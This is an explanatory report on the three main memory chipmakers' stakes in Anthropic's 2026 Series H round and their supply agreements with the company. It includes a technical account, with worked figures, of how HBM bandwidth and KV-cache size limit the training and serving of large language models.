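# Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as investors in Anthropic's Series H

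## What the three chipmakers agreed with Anthropic

Anthropic, the US company that develops the AI model Claude, announced on 28 May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H funding round. Most of the backers it named were investment firms, but the list also included the three companies that make most of the world's computer memory: Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron Technology of the United States. Anthropic called these three "strategic infrastructure partners", a term with no legal meaning.

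### The Series H round

Companies that sell shares privately usually letter their funding rounds from A onward, and few reach H. *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) lists Facebook, Lyft, Discord and Slack among those that did. Anthropic's round was also far larger than most. Anthropic (2026) gave its valuation as $965 billion "post-money", which includes the new cash; without that cash, investors valued the company at $900 billion. The valuation had been $380 billion in February, according to a Korea Herald report that The Tribune ran as *Samsung, SK Hynix back Anthropic, valuation goes up to $965 Billion*. Anthropic also said that its run-rate revenue, a recent pace of sales projected over a full year, had passed $47 billion earlier in May.

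Anthropic said that $15 billion of the $65 billion came from earlier investment commitments by "hyperscalers", the largest cloud computing companies. It named only Amazon, for $5 billion. Lee's *Samsung, SK hynix back Anthropic in $65B round* also names Google and Broadcom as sources of the $15 billion, though Broadcom is a chip designer, not a cloud company.

That leaves $50 billion, which must include the chipmakers' money. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Anthropic named another 24 investors before the chipmakers. If everyone paid the same price per share, $50 billion bought about 5% of the company. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron shared that 5% with 28 others, so their holdings from this round were a small part of Anthropic, even if they invested large sums.

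### Two sentences in the announcement

Anthropic gave the chipmakers two sentences. In the first it listed them as joining the other investors, and credited their technologies with "a critical role in the world's supply of memory, storage, and logic chips". In the second it predicted that, as demand for Claude grows, "these relationships will help us scale our compute reliably". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing capacity.)

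Neither sentence contains an amount of money, a quantity of chips, a price or a duration. The first is about the world's supply, not Anthropic's. The second is a forecast about relationships, which could mean anything from a contract to informal contact.

In the announcement's next paragraph, Anthropic wrote that it had signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five. (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw.) Anthropic was therefore willing to publish quantities for some of its contracts, but it gave none for memory. A memory supply contract may still have existed in May, since chipmakers guard their prices and volumes closely, but the announcement doesn't establish that one did.

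Anthropic gets much of its computing capacity from Amazon, Google and, since the spring, SpaceX. The machines in those companies' data centres already contain memory, which is normally bought by the cloud company or the designer of the processor. Anthropic did not explain how its relationship with a memory maker would lead to more memory in those machines, and the answer is not obvious.

### Memory, storage and logic chips

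The three kinds of product in Anthropic's first sentence do different jobs in a computer.

Memory here mainly means DRAM, the fast working memory that holds whatever a processor is using and loses its contents when the power goes off. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack DRAM chips vertically and mount the stack beside the processor, so data moves between the two very quickly. The processors that run large AI models depend on HBM.

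Storage means NAND flash, which keeps data without power, and the solid-state drives (SSDs) that manufacturers build from it.

A logic chip performs computations rather than storing data. Logic chips include laptop processors and AI accelerators, which are built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are all AI accelerators. Many companies that design logic chips have no factory of their own, so they hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is by far the largest foundry.

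The bottom chip in every HBM stack, the "base die", connects the layers of DRAM above it to the processor. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the sixth and newest generation in volume production, in its own foundry (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). An order for Samsung's memory therefore also brings some work to its logic factories.

In South Korea, the words "logic chips" attracted more attention than anything else in the announcement. Samsung is the only one of the three that runs a large foundry, and the Korea Herald reported speculation that it might manufacture custom processors for Claude. Lee also expected the investment to lay the groundwork for a chip design or manufacturing deal. The wording alone is weak evidence for such a deal, because Anthropic was describing what the three companies make between them, and Samsung makes logic chips.

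### The chipmakers and their market shares

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took 87% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which totaled more than $192.6 billion, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, put the three at 88% and China's CXMT, the fourth-largest maker, at 9% (박, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, 2026). Counterpoint's most recent published shares for HBM are from the second quarter (Jie, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, 2026). All of these are shares of revenue, so they reflect prices as well as output.

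| | Share of DRAM, Q3 2026 (TrendForce) | Share of HBM, Q2 2026 (Counterpoint) | Large foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | 33% | Yes |
| SK Hynix | 28.7% | 50% | No |
| Micron | 20.6% | 18% | No |

Samsung has the broadest business of the three. It leads in both DRAM and NAND flash. Its share of third-quarter NAND revenue was 28%, ahead of SK Hynix in second place with 19%, according to Counterpoint figures in 권 (2026), *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*. Its foundry business is weaker. It ranked second in the world in 2025 with 7.2% of the market, 62.7 percentage points behind TSMC, and the Korea Herald reported that it had lost money for several years. The foundry's customers include Tesla and Nvidia. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion deal in July 2025 for chips that Samsung expects to start making in Taylor, Texas, in 2027. For Nvidia, Samsung makes a processor that runs trained AI models.

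SK Hynix belongs to SK Group, one of South Korea's large family-controlled conglomerates. It built its position in HBM as a key supplier to Nvidia, whose accelerators used the two generations of HBM before HBM4. Micron, the only American company of the three, makes NAND flash as well as DRAM and HBM, and ranks third in both DRAM and HBM.

SK Hynix's lead in HBM may already be gone. In the second quarter of 2025 it had 64% of the market and Samsung had 15%; a year later the gap was 17 points. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판...고객사 추가 공급 요청 지속"* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung told investors on 29 October 2026 that it appeared to have reached its goal of an HBM share equal to its share of DRAM. That would mean about 38%. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein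 inferred both numbers from export statistics for the regions where the two companies produce, so the estimates are rough. SK Hynix maintains that rivals cannot quickly copy its record on quality, production yield and customer trust.

HBM made up only about an eighth of each company's DRAM revenue, based on Bernstein's estimates and TrendForce's figures. Most of the revenue came from ordinary DRAM, although discussions of AI focus mainly on HBM.

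### Owning shares and promising chips

In May, the chipmakers acquired minority stakes in Anthropic, which are too small to give them control of the company. Shareholders receive part of any dividends the company pays and can profit by selling their shares if the price rises. Investors in private funding rounds often negotiate additional rights, such as regular financial information, the right to buy into later rounds, or payment ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes down. A large investor sometimes gets a seat on the board. Anthropic mentioned no such terms for the chipmakers in its announcement.

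A small shareholder cannot tell a company what to buy or from whom, and the company gains no claim on the shareholder's factories. A private company's shares have no public market, so an investor who wants to sell has to find a buyer and often needs the company's consent. Anthropic's investors were in this position until the company listed on the stock market in November.

A supply agreement, by contrast, commits a chipmaker to provide products to a buyer, often for several years. It usually sets the quantities and either a price or a way to determine one, and sometimes the buyer pays part of the money in advance. If the chips don't arrive, the buyer can enforce the contract. Such agreements were becoming more common among large buyers of memory in 2026, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. TrendForce reported that North American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements,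 and that price ceilings in long-term agreements covered nearly half of the DRAM volume that customers were buying by the end of the year.

The two arrangements also differ in who pays: a chipmaker pays Anthropic for shares in a funding round, while Anthropic pays the chipmaker for memory. Either arrangement can exist without the other, and either can end first. A chipmaker that sells its shares must still deliver the memory it promised, and one whose supply agreement expires can keep its shares. In June, Micron became the first of the three to publicly pair its investment with a supply agreement.

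### Events from May to December 2026

Company statements and press reports are mixed together in what followed, and they do not deserve equal trust.

- 28 May: Anthropic announced the Series H and named Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix as strategic infrastructure partners.
- 23 June: The trade press covered a strategic agreement that Micron and Anthropic had announced, which Chen (2026), in *Micron and Anthropic partner to advance next-gen AI infrastructure*, described as a plan to scale AI infrastructure and Mellor (2026), in *Micron invests in Anthropic and grants it a supply deal*, as a supply deal for memory and SSDs.
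- 3 July: Anthropic was exploring a chip of its own and had held talks with Samsung about making it, reported Li (2026), in *Samsung eyes marquee AI win as Anthropic explores custom chip beyond Nvidia*.
- 14 July: Samsung's foundry had won a contract to make Anthropic's chips, according to unnamed sources in Zafar (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer*.
- 28 July: Chang (2026), in *Anthropic seeks SK Hynix supply for AI chips, SK chair says*, reported a public remark by SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, that Anthropic had asked SK Hynix to help supply its in-house chip project.
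- 7 August: Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, described a chip for running finished models, with Samsung as the reported manufacturer.
- 29 October: Samsung said that it had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, and that major customers were still asking for more.
- November: Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market.
- 1 December: TrendForce's third-quarter figures showed DRAM revenue up 24.5% in three months, and it forecast further price rises for the fourth quarter.

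### Four readings of the stakes

A memory maker and an AI developer could each have more than one reason to want the memory maker to own shares in the developer.

Anthropic's wording suggests that the stakes help it secure memory while supply is short. The Korean press described them as a way for the chipmakers to win orders from a fast-growing customer and learn early what kind of chips its future models will need. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron may also have invested for the same reason as the investment funds in the round, because they expected Anthropic to become more valuable. The least flattering explanation is vendor financing, in which suppliers give a customer money that it spends on their products, so the chipmakers would be funding part of the demand for their own chips.

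## How memory limits the training and serving of AI models

All four explanations assume that Anthropic needs a great deal of memory. It does, and the reason is the way language models produce text.

A model such as Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets during training. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To generate a token, an accelerator multiplies numbers representing the text so far by the weights, one layer at a time, and uses the result to pick the token. It repeats this process from the first layer for each new token.

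### Why an accelerator waits

A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, too much to fit in a processor's on-chip memory. Google's TPU 8i, an accelerator for serving finished models, has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by filling very large chips with on-chip memory, but language models outgrew those chips and both companies later had to add DRAM, according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). Other accelerators keep the weights in HBM and read them again for every token.

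That reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. One example is AMD's MI455X accelerator, which Anthropic plans to use from 2027. According to AMD, a rack of 72 can perform up to 1.4 quintillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and each chip's HBM can supply up to 23.3 trillion bytes a second. Each chip could therefore do about 830 operations in the time it takes one byte to arrive. But when a model writes a token for a single user, the chip does only two operations with each one-byte weight, a multiplication and an addition. Its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and making the processor faster would only increase that share.

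Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, note that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening.

### Inside an HBM stack

HBM gets its speed from a very large number of short wires. Vertical connections run through the silicon of up to 16 DRAM chips to the base die. The stack and the processor sit millimetres apart in the same package, which leaves room for far more connections than a circuit board allows. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as the previous generation, and each carries up to 8 gigabits a second, for a total of up to 2,048 gigabytes a second per stack. An ordinary server memory module has 64 data connections and delivers about 51 gigabytes a second.

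Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* counts 12 HBM4 stacks around each MI455X, which works out to 36 gigabytes per stack and 432 gigabytes in all. Designers can't keep adding stacks because the stacks have to fit along the edges of the processor.

HBM has also become more expensive to make. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, as taller stacks became harder to build and package. Over roughly the same period, the price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 DRAM nearly halved. All memory prices jumped in the 2026 shortage, but Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DDR4 prices to diverge again in the long term. Progress in the underlying DRAM has slowed too. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a single chip every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will take more than ten.

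### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Serving a model involves two kinds of work. The first, called prefill, is processing the user's prompt. The accelerator can process all the prompt's tokens at once because it already has the whole text. Each time it reads the weights, it uses them for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic units stay busy and computation usually limits the speed.

A model writes its answer, a step called decoding, one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of decoding.

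Decoding also uses a KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", and uses them again when it processes later tokens. The cache stores these lists so that the accelerator doesn't have to reprocess the entire text to generate each new token. It grows with every token of the prompt and answer, and the accelerator reads it, along with the weights, at each decoding step.

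Recent changes in how people use models have made caches larger. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and every step adds tokens. Users also give models longer documents, and agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) accumulate long histories.

### The size of the KV cache

The size in bytes of one conversation's cache is:

**2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens**

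The formula includes a factor of 2 because the cache holds both keys and values. Attention is the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Heads are parallel copies of this mechanism, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. In standard attention, each query head (a head that looks things up) has its own keys and values, so there are as many KV heads as query heads. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Reviser* (2026) gives the same formula for both, with only the number of KV heads changing.

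Anthropic hasn't published Claude's design, so an open model has to stand in for it. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 94 layers, 64 query heads and 4 KV heads, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Its head dimension is 128, the same figure that *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists for smaller Qwen3 models.

Each token therefore adds 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 = 96,256 values to the cache, or about 193 kilobytes at two bytes per value. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs about 19 gigabytes. Standard attention would need 16 times as much, about 308 gigabytes.

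The model has 235 billion parameters, so its weights take about 235 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware. Loading the weights leaves 53 gigabytes, enough for two of these conversations. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes, enough for the weights and ten conversations. It fits five times as many conversations with only 50% more memory because the weights take up the same space on either chip. Real systems fit somewhat fewer because the software also uses some memory.

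On-chip memory can hold only a little of the cache. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory for the caches of reasoning models, but one chip's 384 megabytes would hold about 2,000 tokens of Qwen's cache.

### Speed, batching and mixture-of-experts models

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only 8 of them, so the model uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. To generate a token at the end of a 100,000-token conversation, the accelerator has to read about 22 gigabytes of weights and 19 gigabytes of cache. A Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second, so this takes about 1.9 milliseconds and limits it to about 530 tokens a second in that conversation. The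 TPU 8i also has 288 gigabytes of HBM but reads it at 8.6 terabytes a second, so its limit is about 210 tokens a second.

A "dense" model of the same size would use all its weights for every token and generate about 87 tokens a second on the Rubin. Mixture-of-experts models need much less bandwidth but just as much capacity, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be in memory. Ma and Patterson count these models among the trends that make serving harder, since developers have used the saved bandwidth to build much larger ones.

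Models process prompts far faster than they generate text. Processing a 100,000-token prompt takes this model about 20 quadrillion operations, which an MI455X could do in about one second at its peak 8-bit speed. In the same time, the chip could generate at most about 565 tokens.

Operators get more from each reading of the weights by batching, which means generating one token for each of many users at once. In a dense model, a single reading of the weights can serve 64 users. A mixture-of-experts model gains more slowly as the batch grows, because different tokens use different experts. If experts were assigned at random, two tokens would use about 12% of the experts in a layer, ten would use 48%, and 64 would use 98%. With 64 users, the accelerator therefore reads almost the whole model at every step, but this amounts to less than 4 gigabytes per user, compared with 22 for a user served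 alone.

Users can't share caches the way they share the weights, unless their conversations begin with the same text. The caches alone for sixty-four conversations of 100,000 tokens each need 1.2 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of four Rubin GPUs. A shortage of capacity therefore makes the bandwidth problem worse, because it limits how many users can share each reading of the weights.

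For this reason, operators spread large models over many accelerators. A rack of 72 Rubins has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for one copy of Qwen's weights and roughly 1,060 long conversations. Memory still limits speed, because a Rubin takes 13 milliseconds to read its whole HBM once. With the rack full, each user therefore gets at most 76 tokens a second.

### Memory for training

Training needs more memory per parameter than serving does. Besides the weights, the accelerators hold a gradient for each weight, which indicates how to adjust it. They also hold the optimizer state, usually running averages of past gradients and a more precise copy of the weights, and the activations, which are the intermediate results of processing a batch of text and are needed to compute the gradients.

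A common training recipe uses two bytes per parameter for the weights, two for the gradients and twelve for the optimizer state. For a model of Qwen's size, that comes to 3.8 terabytes, or the full memory of 14 Rubins, not counting activations. The memory needed for activations depends on how much text the accelerators process at once. Developers can discard some activations and recompute them later, which saves memory but requires more computation.

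Training resembles prefill in that the accelerators process many tokens together, so bandwidth matters less. Google's latest chips reflect this difference between training and serving. According to figures in heise online, the TPU 8i has a third more HBM and about a third more bandwidth than the TPU 8t, the training version, but a fifth less computing power. Google gave the training chip 12.5% more memory capacity than its predecessor, Ironwood, but 11.5% less bandwidth. The slower memory improved manufacturing yield and lowered cost, according to an analysis cited by Tom's Hardware.

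Training and serving overlap more than those two chips suggest. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model writes many answers by ordinary decoding and learns from their scores. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Some of the research spending presumably paid for decoding too, so bandwidth probably limits more of Anthropic's work than the share spent on serving customers suggests.

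### DRAM and SSDs in the data centre

Data centres also contain large amounts of memory that is cheaper and slower than the memory in accelerators. The approximate capacities and speeds below come from Ma and Patterson. The last column shows how long each device would take to read the 19-gigabyte cache from the Qwen example.

| | Capacity | Read speed | Time to read the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.012 seconds |
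| DDR5 module (ordinary DRAM) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.4 seconds |
| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 5 seconds |

Ordinary DRAM serves the general-purpose processors that prepare data, schedule requests and run the programs that agents use. SSDs hold training data, the weights of models not in use, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a training run that let it resume after a failure. Slow storage can also delay the accelerators. Google's new TPUs can load data from storage into HBM without passing it through the general-purpose processor, and Google claims their storage access is ten times as fast as Ironwood's, according to NAND Research.

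An AI developer concerned about memory therefore has reason to consider all three products, and the reported scope of Micron's June agreement is consistent with that.

### HBM in one gigawatt

AI companies announce capacity in gigawatts. Estimating how much memory that capacity includes requires knowing a rack's memory and power draw, and the power draw is harder to establish. AlgeriaTech News, a minor source, reports that AMD's 72-accelerator Helios rack draws close to 245 kilowatts. That is plausible, since each accelerator draws more than 2 kilowatts and the rack also contains processors and networking equipment.

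It also matters whether "a gigawatt" covers only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. One campus that Anthropic will use in Louisiana draws 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*. If that ratio is typical, about a quarter of a site's power does not reach the computing equipment.

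AMD's Helios rack holds 31.1 terabytes of HBM. If the gigawatt covers only computing equipment, it can power about 4,080 of these racks, which hold 127 petabytes in total (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). If it covers the whole site, it can power about 3,030 racks, which hold 94 petabytes. Nvidia's Rubin rack has a third less memory, so if it draws as much power as the Helios rack, the totals are 84 and 63 petabytes.

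A gigawatt of current accelerators thus contains between 63 and 127 petabytes of HBM, or 1.7 to 3.5 million stacks of the size used in the MI455X.

### Anthropic's announced capacity

Anthropic has given figures for three large computing agreements. In April it committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's technology, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. It said it already used more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and that nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity would be online by the end of 2026.

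The stated size of the agreement with Google and Broadcom grew over time. Anthropic (2026) first described it as "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom's securities filing, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, put Broadcom's part at about 3.5 gigawatts and made Anthropic's use of it dependent on Anthropic's "continued commercial success". The Series H announcement in May put the agreement at five gigawatts. In July, AMD announced up to two more gigawatts, the first of which will start arriving in the first half of 2027.

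| | Announced capacity | Estimated HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to 5 GW | 310–640 petabytes |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | 310–640 petabytes |
| AMD | up to 2 GW | 190–250 petabytes |
| Total | up to 12 GW | about 800–1,500 petabytes |

The AMD row uses AMD's own memory figures. The other two are based on the assumption that Amazon's and Google's chips carry about as much memory per watt as AMD's and Nvidia's, which may be wrong. A TPU 8t with 216 gigabytes falls within the range only if it draws between 1.7 and 3.4 kilowatts, including its share of the site's other power use. It has about a third of the MI455X's peak computing power, so it could well draw less than 1.7 kilowatts, in which case Google's row is too low. Amazon's agreement also covers Trainium4 and possibly later chips, whose memory could be quite different.

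Suppliers will deliver all this over several years. The newsletter Measured AI, which Parekh cites, projects that Anthropic's total capacity will rise from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The 4.5 gigawatts added in 2027 would need roughly 280 to 570 petabytes of HBM.

Some of the computing capacity Anthropic has contracted may arrive late or not at all. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) reports that Anthropic had contracted about 15 gigawatts by October, but only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts could be matched to specific sites. In other cases, the memory is already in place. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, give it access to Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns.

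Anthropic is short of compute. It admitted in April that growth had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it described a "compute-constrained environment" in which demand exceeds supply (quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic did not blame memory in either statement. Global Data Center Hub concludes from the prospectus that electrical power is the tightest constraint, because some of the power contracts run for 20 years.

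Power and memory can both be constraints. When a site's power supply is fixed, the capacity and bandwidth of each accelerator's HBM, which depend mostly on chip design, determine how many users the site can serve. A memory maker has more influence over the number of accelerators, since none can be finished without HBM, though it normally sells the HBM to the accelerator's designer and not to Anthropic.

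Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it. Forlini reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it has to decide on much of its 2027 hardware during 2026. Anthropic Direct, and any chip of its own, would give the company more say over which memory goes into its machines.

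### Ways to use less memory

Developers already use grouped-query attention, which cuts Qwen's cache to a sixteenth of the size it would otherwise be. The 19 gigabytes in the worked example is the size after that reduction.

Some models go further and store keys and values in a compressed form, but the benefit depends on the software. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small Chinese model, is designed to store only 576 values per token in each layer. When *Positions Are Not Facts* measured it in the standard mode of Transformers, a widely used software library, the software unpacked the compressed data before storing it. The cache held 5,120 values per token in each layer, about nine times what the design requires. Across 27 layers, that came to 138,240 values per token, more than for the much bigger Qwen3-235B-A22B.

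Lower precision means using fewer bits for each number. With one byte per cached value instead of two, the Rubin in the worked example holds five long conversations instead of two. With 4-bit weights as well, it holds 17. But rounding introduces errors that tend to get worse as the number of bits falls, so an operator has to check how much quality a given model loses.

Operators can also move caches out of HBM when users pause between messages. While the model is writing, the cache has to stay in HBM, because decoding reads all of it every few milliseconds and DRAM and SSDs are too slow for that. During a pause, an operator can move the cache to DRAM and then reload it in under half a second, whereas an MI455X would need at least a second to rebuild it. Reloading from a single SSD would take longer than rebuilding, so operators who use SSDs have to read from several at once. Moving caches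 saves HBM and computation but increases demand for DRAM and flash, which the chipmakers also sell.

High-bandwidth flash, a proposed product that stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM, would go further. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined the development. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 gigabytes and match an HBM4 stack's read speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights, which don't change while a model is in service, but not caches. With Qwen's weights in flash, a Rubin could use all its HBM for caches and hold 14 long conversations instead of two.

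None of this has visibly reduced total demand for memory. AMD's MI455X has one and a half times as much HBM as the chip it replaces, and AMD advertises the extra memory as room for larger models, longer contexts and more users. Google's engineers said at Hot Chips, an industry conference, that serving models needs more HBM bandwidth, according to ServeTheHome. DRAM revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of rising prices, and Samsung had already sold its HBM for 2027.

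The likely explanation is that AI companies have more customers than they can serve, as Anthropic said of itself in October. An operator in that position uses any memory it saves to take on more users or allow longer conversations, and it keeps ordering accelerators. If demand for Claude fell below the capacity on order, the same memory-saving techniques would let Anthropic serve its customers with fewer accelerators, and the memory makers would sell less.

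## The view that the stakes secure scarce memory

In 2026 customers wanted more memory than Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could make, so the three had little reason to fear a fall in demand. Anthropic presented their investment in its funding round as a way to keep adding computing capacity. A month later Tom Brown, its co-founder and chief compute officer, said more directly in an announcement by Micron (2026) that working with the chipmaker would help Anthropic "secure the supply we need".

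Memory makers need years to expand production, so for now they can't fill every customer's order. Anthropic has only recently started buying memory, and it competes for supply with Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which have bought in bulk for years. On this view, owning part of Anthropic gives the chipmakers a reason to keep it supplied, because their stakes could lose value if it runs short of memory.

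### The 2026 shortage

Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they negotiate with manufacturers, often every quarter. In January 2026 TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 55–60% for ordinary DRAM and 33–38% for NAND flash in a single quarter. A month later it raised those forecasts to 90–95% for DRAM and 55–60% for NAND. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, by TrendForce's estimate, to $192.6 billion in the same quarter of 2026, more than four and a half times as much. Manufacturers usually ship around a fifth more memory each year, so the average price must have risen almost fourfold.

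Even Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, called memory prices "abnormal" in July and warned of "chipflation", according to Daum News' *SK chief says U.S. plants are in the works* (2026). His company was profiting greatly from these prices. Ramaswamy's *SK Hynix Is the Overlooked Memory Chip Maker* cites analysts who expected sales to grow 159% at SK Hynix and 191% at Micron in 2026.

Suppliers had already committed much of their memory output, so Anthropic could not get it simply by outbidding other buyers. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed all the DRAM, NAND and HBM it would make in 2026. In December, Micron said it had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply and could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several important customers. The Korea Times (2026) reported in May that SK Hynix still couldn't fill every request, and that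 more and more customers were asking for long contracts. By the end of October, Samsung had sold its HBM for 2027 as well.

Customers have since reserved output even further ahead. *앤트로픽, 상장 앞두고 ‘HBM 공급 제약’ 명시...SK하이닉스 등 3사 거명* (전, 2026) reports that SK Hynix announced on 28 October that it had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, including large cloud companies. The agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Most last five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. Buyers without such an agreement have to compete for the remaining output.

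HBM makes the shortage of ordinary memory worse. Micron told investors in March 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E, then the newest generation, takes about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard server DRAM. HBM chips need extra area for their vertical connections, and manufacturers lose more of them to defects because one bad chip can ruin a stack. Micron expected an even higher ratio for HBM4. At three to one, the 63 to 127 petabytes of HBM in a gigawatt of accelerators use as much wafer as 3 to 6 million ordinary 64-gigabyte server modules.

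New factories would ease the shortage, but they take years to start producing. Micron announced a large DRAM factory in Boise, Idaho, in September 2022 and expects its first wafers in mid-2027. It broke ground on another in New York in January 2026 and expects it to add supply from 2030. Buying a finished building saves some time. Micron agreed to acquire a factory from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC in January 2026, but it didn't expect meaningful DRAM output there until the second half of 2027.

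Chey has said the shortage could last until 2030, according to The Information. A seller benefits when customers believe this, because those customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. But Micron's construction schedule makes a quick end to the shortage unlikely unless demand falls.

### The Micron agreement of 22 June

Micron and Anthropic published the most complete account of what a strategic infrastructure partner does. Their agreement has four parts.

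The companies will jointly study how memory and storage perform under different workloads and interact with the rest of Anthropic's systems. They expect the work to make memory faster and more energy-efficient, and to improve "token economics", which presumably means a lower cost for each token that Claude reads or writes. Micron will also supply Anthropic with memory and storage. It already uses Claude for coding and is applying it to more complex tasks in engineering, manufacturing and other departments. Micron also invested in the Series H.

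The joint study could save memory as well as improve it. For example, it could show which KV caches Anthropic can move from HBM to DRAM or SSDs without slowing Claude down. During a shortage, that knowledge may be as useful to Anthropic as extra chips.

Micron's wording on supply is less specific than the headlines. It described a supply agreement "spanning Micron's industry-leading data center portfolio". The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* lists HBM, DRAM and SSDs as the products Micron will supply. The list is probably right, since the portfolio includes all three, but Micron named them when it described the joint study, not in its paragraph on supply. Micron also did not say that the contract runs for several years, and applied "multi-year" only to Anthropic's growth.

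Neither company disclosed:

- how much Micron invested
- how many chips or drives Micron will deliver, and whether the quantities are firm
- the price, the method for setting it, or any payment in advance
- when deliveries begin and when the contract ends
- whether Micron will deliver to Anthropic or to the companies that build its machines
- whether the supply agreement depends in any way on Micron's shares

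*Micron, Anthropic sign AI infrastructure supply agreement* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, also reported that the financial terms of the supply agreement and the investment were undisclosed. The lack of a known link between the shares and the supply weakens the argument that the shares secured the memory. Micron announced the two deals together, which suggests that the companies negotiated them together. But Micron may have demanded shares as a condition of the contract, Anthropic may have offered shares to get it, or each deal may have been useful enough to happen without the other.

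### Agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix

The evidence for the two Korean companies is a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had signed supply deals with both Samsung and SK Hynix, though he gave no details. He was speaking at an AI summit that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, hosted in San Francisco on 24 July, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Samsung Elec, SK Group seal $950 bln deals* (2026).

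Amodei's statement is good evidence that the deals exist, because he heads the company that signed them, he spoke on the record, and senior people from both suppliers were at the event. It is poor evidence of what the deals contain, because Reuters only paraphrased him, in a passage about Anthropic's reported plan to design its own chip, on which he declined to comment. A "supply deal" with SK Hynix almost certainly means memory, but with Samsung it could also mean foundry work.

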